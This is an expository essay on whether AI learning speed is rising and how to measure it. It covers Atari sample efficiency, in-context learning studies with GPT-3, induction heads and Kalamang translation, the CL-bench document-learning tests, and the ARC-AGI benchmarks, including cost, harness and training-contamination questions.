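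Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether early AGI would be worth paying for. Yudkowsky compared it to human evolution. An investor who wanted fast animals would have bred cheetahs, because human intelligence gave no advantage in speed until people were clever enough to build vehicles, and by then the contest was nearly over. Christiano answered that even mediocre AGI would be extremely valuable for speeding up research, including AI research. Many investors would therefore enter the field years before the end, making large, easy gains rare.

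Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly came to agree on the Atari result. Yudkowsky conceded that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal pace of software improvement, which is consistent with Dorner's Atari range. DeepMind published similar work almost immediately, so the outsiders were not far ahead of it. A DeepMind employee reported, through another participant, that the company had tried the main idea earlier and dropped it because it did not help when data were plentiful. Yudkowsky granted that Christiano's view had done better in this case.

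He still had two reservations. Even if progress is jerky, most weeks will look smooth, so Christiano should be right about many small developments and wrong about a few large ones. One episode can't show whether progress is smooth or jerky. He also thought the size of a gain might not matter much, because a 20% improvement could have large consequences if it made something work that had not worked before. That possibility is a problem for using learning speed as an early sign, since the doubling time would look normal until after the improvement had crossed the threshold where things start to work.

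### Atari since 2021

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues soon reached EfficientZero's level without search. Their algorithm BBF, described in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), uses a much larger network than DQN's, trains eight times for every step of play and regularly resets part of the network so that early experience does not dominate. On 55 games it roughly matched DQN with a five-hundredth of the play. It needed half of one graphics processor for about ten hours, whereas EfficientZero used four graphics processors and about 512 CPU cores for eight and a half hours.

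In the same year, *SpeedyZero* (Mei, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cut the time to human-level scores to 35 minutes. It used 300,000 samples, three times the Atari 100k budget, so it took less time than a human tester but not less play. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) then raised the median within the budget to 129%, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the best program.

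Two papers report small gains over BBF. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses several networks that check one another's estimates. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, was 107%, compared with 105% for BBF. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF and raised the same measure from 84% to 96%, with fewer rounds of training per step than BBF normally uses. This took about eight times the computation. When they instead made a single network about five times larger, the score fell to 72%.

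| Program | Year | Mean | Median | Games above the human tester (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% | 2 |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% | 42% | 7 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% | 15 |
| Controlled bootstrapping | 2026 | 180% | 105% | 14 |

The number of games on which the best program beat the tester rose from 2 to 14 in two years and has hardly changed in the five years since. EfficientZero V2 scored zero in *Freeway*, where the tester scored about 30. If sample efficiency had kept doubling every 10 to 18 months after 2021, programs would by now need 2 to 11 minutes of play to reach the human median. The 2026 programs still use the full two hours. Scores after a fixed amount of play can miss some progress, since a program may reach an easier target sooner without getting a higher final score.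 Even so, the period of rapid improvement seems to have been short.

One likely reason for the slowdown, which Dorner had named in advance, is that gains from tuning run out. Researchers also moved on to other problems, and in 2023 Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues were already asking whether continuing with Atari 100k had any value. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that learning in general has stopped getting faster. The burst of progress before it was also poor evidence that AGI was close.

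The methods have carried over to simulated robots better than to real ones. EfficientZero could handle only a few simple control tasks, because its search needed a short list of possible actions. Version 2 samples promising actions from a continuous range, and outperformed DreamerV3, a widely used general-purpose algorithm, on 50 of 66 tasks across Atari and simulated control. Wang and colleagues left robotic manipulation for future work. They credit the Dreamer algorithms, which also learn a model and practise inside it, with learning directly in the real world. But they cite a robot-hand controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of varied shapes. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which describes a low-cost physical test platform for reinforcement learning, calls the old budget of 200 million frames impractical in its setting.

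Christiano had said he would be truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be crucial to making reinforcement learning work for robots. Nothing in this later work suggests that it was.

Language models generally play Atari games less well than programs trained specifically for them. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 30-second stretches of play. Programs trained for a single game came first on 14 of the 16 games. Those programs had practised at length, so the result reflects skill more than learning speed. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) comes closer to measuring learning speed. It recorded how people and reasoning models explore unfamiliar environments, and found that people moved from random clicks to purposeful actions sooner than that year's models did. The interactive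 ARC games were also designed to measure this gap.

Language modelling gives some support to both sides of the 2021 debate. It was a fairly neglected field in 2016 on Christiano's own scale, and within five years it became the main route to general systems, as Yudkowsky's argument allows. But investors noticed the field well before those systems could do most human work, and by 2021 it was already among the more crowded fields on Christiano's scale.

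## GPT-3 and its successors: learning from examples in the prompt

The programs that learned Atari games changed their parameters throughout training. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 drew attention for in-context learning, which leaves the parameters unchanged. A user types a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and the model often completes the next one correctly. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) contrasted this with fine-tuning, then the usual way to adapt a language model, which required further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. With 64 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did better on a set of trivia questions than the best fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory.

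GPT-3 needed very few examples in its prompt to do a task, although it had already trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. Many people saw this as a step towards AGI because the same model could do such different tasks. It turned out to be hard to measure whether GPT-3 was learning the tasks from the examples, and whether larger models learned faster.

### How examples helped larger models

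A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a word into French. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example. A few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, which usually left room for between 10 and 100 examples.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and tested each in these three ways. One task was to remove stray symbols from a word, such as turning "p.l/a!n e;t" back into "planet". Given only the instruction, GPT-3 got 8.3% of the words right. One example raised this to 45.4%, and a hundred raised it to 67.2%. With a hundred examples, the 13-billion-parameter model reached 27.3% and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 4.2%.

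Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models might be better at meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Ordinary text contains many short runs of similar items, such as lists of sums or of words with their translations. A model that works out what a list is about from the first few items will predict the rest better, so training on text rewards quick learning within a passage. Slow training thus produces a model that can learn quickly from its prompt.

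If each larger model gets more out of the same examples, then a large enough one should be able to learn an unfamiliar job from a manual and a few demonstrations, as a new employee does. Such a system would be very close to AGI if AGI is defined by the ability to learn. It could also take on tasks that nobody had trained it for, which matters if AGI is defined by the work a system can do. This argument holds only if the benefit of examples grows with model size and the models are learning new tasks rather than recognising old ones.

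The GPT-3 results don't fully support the claim that larger models gain more from examples. On trivia questions, examples added 15.7 points to the 13-billion-parameter model's score but only 6.9 to the largest model's, perhaps because the largest already knew more of the answers. Extra examples can also lower a model's score. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15% with no examples, 73% with one and 56% with fifty.

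After one example of the symbol task, the largest model scored 45.4% and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 6.6%, a gap of 38.8 points. Another 99 examples raised both scores by about 21 points and widened the gap only slightly, to 39.9 points. The largest model got much more from the instruction and the first example, but its learning curve was hardly any steeper after that.

### A score that stayed the same

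Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured learning from the prompt without choosing particular tasks. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, so better predictions mean lower loss. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on and the model has more to work with. Their in-context learning score is

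score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. The more negative the score, the more the model has gained from the text in between.

The score was nearly the same for all the models compared, from small two-layer networks to one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better at every position in the text, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. After that, large and small models improved by about the same amount. Using positions other than the 50th and 500th made little difference, and some choices gave small models slightly better scores.

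Part of the conflict with the GPT-3 results comes from the choice of scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 over a text and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1. Both have a score of −0.4. In probabilities, the small model goes from 1.8% to 2.7% and the large one from 8.2% to 12.2%. Each multiplies its probability by about 1.5, so they appear to learn equally on a logarithmic scale. But the large model gains 4 percentage points and the small one less than 1, so the large one appears to learn faster when the gain is measured in percentage points. Olsson and colleagues add that an equal reduction in loss is probably harder for a large model because it has less room to improve.

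The score is also limited because it averages over every kind of token, and most ordinary text doesn't teach the reader a task. A model could become much better at following a new procedure with little change in its average loss on novels and web pages. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a general speedup in learning from context than against a speedup on particular tasks.

Olsson and colleagues also found a likely mechanism in parts of the network they call induction heads. These find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Doctor Okafor", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely the next time "Doctor" appears. Induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as the in-context learning score improves sharply. Removing them from small models greatly reduced learning from context,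 but for large models the evidence is only correlational.

That sharp improvement during training is almost worthless as an early sign of AGI, because it would appear whether AGI was near or not. It happens in two-layer networks that are nowhere near AGI, and the score hardly changes afterward, however much longer the model trains. A forecaster who saw only the improvement might have mistaken it for a breakthrough.

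### Learning a task or recognising one

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 might simply be identifying tasks it had learned in training. They thought it probably learned from the prompt how to unscramble words, since such puzzles are unlikely to be common in ordinary text, but that it must have learned to translate during training. A prompt with three French translations may do little more than indicate that the user wants French.

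Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones. They used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, and usually put 16 examples in the prompt. Six language models, each run in two ways, generally lost between 0 and 5 percentage points, whereas a model that learned the task from the examples should have done much worse.

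Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer directly. Using more than eight examples helped little, although extra labelled data usually helps a lot in ordinary training. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly showed the models the kind of text involved, the possible answers and the format.

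Random answers are a fairly mild test, though. With two possible answers, about half of the random ones are still correct, and there is no consistent new rule to learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by researchers at Google and two universities, describes a harder test that reversed every answer in the examples, so that "positive" meant negative and vice versa. A model that is normally right 90% of the time should score only 10% against the original answers if it fully adopts the reversed rule.

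Small models hardly changed their answers. Accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM. The researchers also replaced the answers with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", which hurt small models badly and large ones only a little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did no better than guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter version did well.

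Size alone doesn't explain how models respond to reversed answers. The original GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but its accuracy fell only to chance when the answers were reversed. The size of text-davinci-002 is not public. PaLM provides a cleaner comparison because its versions had the same training data and differed only in size. Further training on tasks phrased as instructions improved PaLM's scores with "foo" and "bar", but the model no longer followed reversed answers more often than chance.

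*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that reversed answers usually made the predictions of two open model families, LLaMa and Falcon, significantly worse. So these models use the answers in their examples, and large models can learn a rule that contradicts their training. But learning such a rule is far simpler than learning a job. A model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to learn which of two words stands for each, which is a single bit of information.

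### Kalamang from one grammar book

A new language gives a model much more to learn. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a test of translation between English and Kalamang. According to the newsletter article *true zero shot mt*, fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, and it is essentially absent from the text that language models train on. The model receives a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and several hundred translated sentences. It must then translate new sentences.

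Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process the whole book at once. When Google launched the model in 2024, it reported that the model translated Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, highlighted the result. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* compared Google's conclusion to the claims of human parity common in news about machine translation.

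*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) pointed out problems with the comparison. The person wasn't fluent in Kalamang but rated both the model's translations and their own, and may also have learned from the test sentences. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. Above all, nobody had checked which part of the book was helping.

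They therefore split the book into two parts, one containing its example sentences and word pairs with their translations, and the other containing the grammatical explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model, and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters and words they shared with the correct translations.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
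|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples picked to match each sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The book's examples alone gave 85% of the whole book's improvement in translation into Kalamang, and all of it in translation into English. A prompt of about 800 tokens, with examples chosen because they shared words with the sentence to be translated, worked better than the whole book for translation into Kalamang and nearly as well for translation into English.

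The explanations on their own still doubled the score into Kalamang. But they also mention many Kalamang words, so the gain doesn't necessarily show that the model was learning grammar. A simple program that looks up each word in a dictionary and keeps the original word order scores 18.9, not far below Gemini's 22.6 with the explanations. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well. Once they accounted for this, the explanations made no significant difference.

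They also trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences for an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 on translation into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. Learning in the prompt was more convenient than ordinary training, but in this case ordinary training reached about the same level.

Gemini could make some use of grammar. Aycock and colleagues took a standardised list of Kalamang's features, such as its word order, from a database of languages and added it to the example sentences. This made the model up to 3 percentage points better at telling real sentences from scrambled ones, and slightly better at labelling the parts of words. The book is a reference work for linguists, so a person might struggle with it too. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and reasoning models might get more from the explanations.

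The Kalamang result was still a weaker sign of general learning than it first appeared. A learner who understands a grammatical rule can build sentences unlike any in the book, but one who depends on matching words and examples needs new examples for each subject, and many subjects don't have them.

Later papers still use the test without separating the effects of its materials. *Cartridges* (2025) and *SIEVE* (2026) both study ways to store the contents of a long text so that a model needn't reread it every time. Both use the grammar book and 375 translated sentences. *SIEVE* uses an extract of about 50,000 tokens from the book, which includes many word translations. It leaves sample questions out of its appendix so that they don't leak into future training data, a risk that grows with every publication on Kalamang. Researchers could repeat the test with hundreds of other languages that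 have reference grammars, though a model may have trained on some of those too.

### Learning from manuals, laws and data

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models learn from long documents in many fields. Experts wrote or collected 500 documents with material that models were unlikely to know, and set 1,899 tasks on them. Some of the material is fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country. Some is real but with the facts altered, and some is very new or obscure. The experts spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks.

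As a check, Dou and colleagues also gave a model the tasks without the documents, and it solved less than 1% of them. With the documents, the ten models they tested solved 17.2% on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these February 2026 results are a baseline rather than a measure of what the best models can do now.

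In one task, a user of an imaginary drone delivery service asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind, and demanded a command to override the safety checks. The manual contained no such command. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one and offered an alternative, but it left out the command for requesting airspace, which the manual required, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria and counted as a failure.

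This strict scoring may understate the models' understanding, because an answer must meet all of a task's criteria, of which there are 16.6 on average. If a model met each criterion independently with probability p, it would solve about p¹⁶·⁶ of the tasks. A score of 23.7% would then correspond to meeting about 92% of the criteria, and meeting 97% would raise the score to about 60%. The criteria aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but they show how a modest improvement could look like a sudden leap in learning ability.

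Some of the failures also had little to do with learning. Between 33% and 46% of the failed answers, depending on the model, broke a rule about format. More often, the answers ignored or misapplied something in the document. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the tasks' detailed requirements to the task or document, most of them to an explicit statement, so failure was rarely due to missing information. The paper also tested twelve existing methods for helping models learn from documents, which did only a little better than putting the full text in the prompt.

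Newer models did not always learn better. GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1% of the tasks, fewer than the older GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 more often lost track of long chains of cause and effect and broke constraints stated in the text. A newer model can evidently score higher on other tests while being worse at learning from documents. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

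The hardest tasks required models to infer a rule, for example from experimental data governed by a physical law or by acting in a simulated environment. The models solved about 11% of these tasks, roughly 6 percentage points below their rate on tasks where the document stated the rules. This is a concern for the argument about AGI, since much of what people learn at work is not written down.

*CLBench-V* (2026) extends the idea to images, charts, maps and scanned pages. It sorts tasks into three levels: finding information in the material, applying new information, and learning new knowledge well enough to use it elsewhere. These levels make it possible to check whether an overall score improved because models had become better at reading charts.

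These tests only partly measure how an AI agent learns from its own experience. About half of the tasks in *CL-bench* build on earlier ones, but experts wrote the material in advance. A model that learns from experience has to choose what to try, notice what went wrong and do better on the next attempt, which interactive ARC puzzles test more directly. It also has to remember what it learned. A model loses what it picked up from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless someone saves that information and supplies it again or trains it into the parameters, as *SIEVE* tries to do.

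### What a sound test needs

A better experiment would have to use new material, since a model might score well on familiar material just by recognising it. The tester should also run the model without the material, because it is hard to guarantee that the material is new, and a capable model can sometimes guess the answers. The tester should also vary the amount of material, since a single score shows how much a model can do after learning, but not how quickly it learned.

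| Test | New material? | Score without the material? | Learning curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, symbol removal | Probably | Yes, 8.3% | Yes |
| Olsson and colleagues' score | No, ordinary text | No | Yes, by position in the text |
| Min and colleagues, random answers | No, familiar tasks | Yes | Yes, but nearly flat after eight examples |
| Aycock and colleagues, Kalamang | Yes | Yes, 11.0 into Kalamang | Partly, with different kinds of material |
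| *CL-bench* | Yes | Yes, under 1% | No |

A learning curve doesn't show how to compare models that start from different levels. Subtracting the starting score favours whichever model has more room to improve, and the result depends on the scale. Counting the examples each model needs to reach the same score avoids both problems, and Dorner measured sample efficiency on Atari this way. On the symbol task, GPT-3 got 45.4% with one example, while the smaller 13-billion-parameter model got 27.3% with a hundred, so GPT-3 needed at most a hundredth as many examples to reach 27.3%. This is much better evidence for faster learning than the difference in points, although GPT-3 may also have been better at spelling to begin with.

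*CL-bench* could provide the same kind of evidence if testers gave models a tenth of the worked data in a document, then half, then all of it. This would work well for the tasks with experimental data, but not for those that depend on a stated rule, because a model can't apply a rule it hasn't seen. If each new generation of models needed fewer measurements to find the same law, and still failed without any, that would be a real increase in learning speed.

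## ARC-AGI: tests of how efficiently a system learns a new task

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. To measure it, Chollet also published a thousand visual puzzles designed to be new to both the system taking the test and its makers. These puzzles became the first of three benchmarks now called ARC-AGI. Language models did badly on the first benchmark for about five years and on the third for about five months.

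### Why skill alone proves little

Chollet argued that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know about in advance. They can build in prior knowledge, as when an engineer solves a problem and writes the solution into a program. They can also supply enough experience to cover nearly every situation. A program that stores millions of moments from a video game, each with a good response, can play well by looking up the closest match. OpenAI Five, a program that played *Dota 2*, beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

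When a person plays chess well, we can infer that the person learns well, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a machine whose makers may have bought the skill. Chollet therefore counts what went into a skill as well as the skill itself. In simplified form, a system earns for each task

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people value. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is the more intelligent. Experience includes only information that is relevant and new to the learner, so a fast learner loses nothing by sitting through repetition.

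Generalisation difficulty is how far a learner has to go beyond what worked on the practice examples. Suppose the practice examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the next number is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails, but a program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet measures the difficulty by program length, as the share of a good solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the system's starting program and the shortest program that got every practice example right. If that practice solution also works on the test, the difficulty is zero and the system scores zero, however skilled it is. No method can find the shortest program in every case, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores.

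The formula leaves out computation, time and energy, which Chollet mentioned as other kinds of efficiency one could add. The omission mattered little in 2019 but became important once a company was willing to spend thousands of dollars on one puzzle.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. On that weaker view, a high ARC-AGI score is still evidence of intelligence.

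### One puzzle from the first test

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has an average of 3.3 examples. Each example is a pair of grids of coloured cells, an input and an output, and the same hidden rule turns every input in the puzzle into its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

In one puzzle, the input contains a red shape and a blue shape with a gap between them. In the output, the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. Many rules would fit a single example. The red shape might always move down, or always move by the same number of cells. An example with a different gap or direction eliminates these and leaves "move towards blue until contact". The solver then builds the output for a new input, choosing the size of the grid and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, though the original benchmark allowed three attempts.

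The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth: objects hold together, some things pursue goals, small quantities can be compared, and shapes have insides and outsides. They involve no words or school knowledge. Chollet designed them this way so that people and machines could start with similar knowledge. He also kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not solve them first and write the answers into a program.

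### o3 and the price of a puzzle

In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, taking four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, and Chollet wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need to be updated for o3.

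Scores had risen more before o3 than this comparison suggests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that specialised programs had reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in the foundation's 2024 contest. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the organisation to run such contests. The programs used a new technique called test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in a puzzle before the model answers. o3's cheaper result was about 22 points above the best earlier solver, not 70, although the two were tested on different hidden puzzles. It was the first time a general language model had reached such a score.

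o3 was expensive to run on puzzles that take people about 30 seconds each. Willison noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. At the same price for computation, the other setting would have cost about $2,900 a puzzle. By the following April, some estimates were ten times as high, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. The same article cites Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, who calculated that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

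ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* denied that brute computation explained the result and called it "a genuine breakthrough". The numbers partly support this. Using 172 times as much computation as o3's low-compute setting reduced the failure rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, a much smaller improvement than that setting had made over GPT-4o. But even the low-compute setting used a lot of computation. It made six attempts at each puzzle, or about 250,000 words if they were as long as the others. ARC Prize's post describes o3 as searching through possible written solutions, with the language model guiding the search. This is still efficient learning by Chollet's formula, because o3 saw only a few examples of each new rule, but o3 learned far more slowly than a person by any measure that includes computation.

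### The second version

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules have more steps, and people need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle. Tests with more than 400 untrained people confirmed that people could solve every puzzle.

The contests on this version require programs to run without the internet on limited hardware. The 2025 winner scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. Large commercial models, which don't face these limits, reached that level sooner. By March 2026, when the third version appeared, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called the first two "effectively saturated", largely because of scaffolding,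 the software that developers put around a model.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how one of the leading contest entries works. Several copies of a language model write programs to transform the grid and test them on the examples. The system then checks their solutions and revises the answers. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices rather than to any single component, which fits steady engineering better than a sudden advance in how machines learn.

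### Games that come without rules

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a better test would be interactive and would score how much feedback a solver needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. Its tasks are small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to find out what these actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers ran random play for a million steps to check that a player could not win any level after the first by luck.

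The score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen. It compares the moves a system uses on each level with those of people who were also new to the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than the human baseline, and a lower score if it finishes them all but needs more moves.

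Action efficiency is closely related to sample efficiency, because each move brings one new observation. It also allows a fairer comparison between people and programs than the Atari tests, where people had prior knowledge that the programs lacked, such as what a ladder is. However, it combines the moves used to discover the rules with those used to carry out a plan, so good planning can make up for slow discovery. It also leaves out reasoning between moves, so a model can write thousands of words about one frame, or simulate the game in a program of its own, without using an action.

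At launch, leading models scored below 1%. Zeng and colleagues put the best verified score at 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each frame to the model and returns its move. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories.

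| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In the offline contest, which limits hardware, the winning entry scored 72.56%. No one has yet claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize for this version.

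The gap between the harnesses is partly due to memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning between moves and compress its history. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its parameters. They reran games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, and anyone can study the public games, so 95.35% is a generous figure. Even so, an inability to learn the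 games can't have been the main reason for the low score in July.

A better harness doesn't explain everything. On ARC Prize's own harness, the best score still rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months.

### Practice, computation or faster learning

Training on similar puzzles is the most damaging explanation for the early rises, because it is what Chollet meant by buying skill. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. Later, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles that gave colours only as numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. Its training data evidently contained a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

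The foundation also described how a company could practise for the test on a large scale. The company would ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, a new one is seldom very different from something the model has seen. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not the companies intended it.

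For the third version, it tried to keep the private games unlike the public ones. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, a test that resembles Chollet's formula. But companies had more than five months between the launch and Astra's result, and they could have invented their own practice games. A game gives clear feedback on whether the player has won, so the same training loop could work. The low number of moves could therefore come from a model that learns quickly or from one that has practised learning this kind of game.

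Extra computation per puzzle explains less of the recent progress than it did with o3 in 2024, when a higher score meant a much larger bill. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. At maximum effort, the model did more reasoning before each move but needed fewer moves, so the whole run cost less. Total costs are still high. Runs in March cost between $2,200 and $8,900, according to the launch leaderboard reposted on the site Elektrine, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

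Search can also solve some ARC-AGI puzzles without much learning. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each.

Very small networks provide a cleaner test because their prior learning is easier to control. ARC Prize gave its top paper award in 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another winner, CompressARC, trained only on the puzzle it was solving and still solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. These networks can only solve grid puzzles, so a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is quite likely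 even if AGI is far off, which makes it poor evidence that AGI is near.

But the small networks may be the best place to look for faster learning. Vakde argues that the puzzles can still measure data efficiency if one ignores language models and methods that use large numbers of artificial puzzles. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. If its training data was as limited as that of the earlier networks, the rise from 8% is better evidence of learning speed than Chen's 91.25%.

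### A few points after a flat line

In December 2024, a few high scores after years near zero weren't enough to establish a trend. Something particular to o3 or to the puzzles might have caused the jump, and two results from one model can't show how the next model will do. But rapid growth also looks like this at first. A score that starts at 0.1% and doubles every six months takes three and a half years to reach 12.8%, then only another year and a half to pass 100%, so someone who waits for a clear trend will lose most of the warning time.

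As with *CL-bench*, all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Chollet listed this scoring method as a weakness of the original test.

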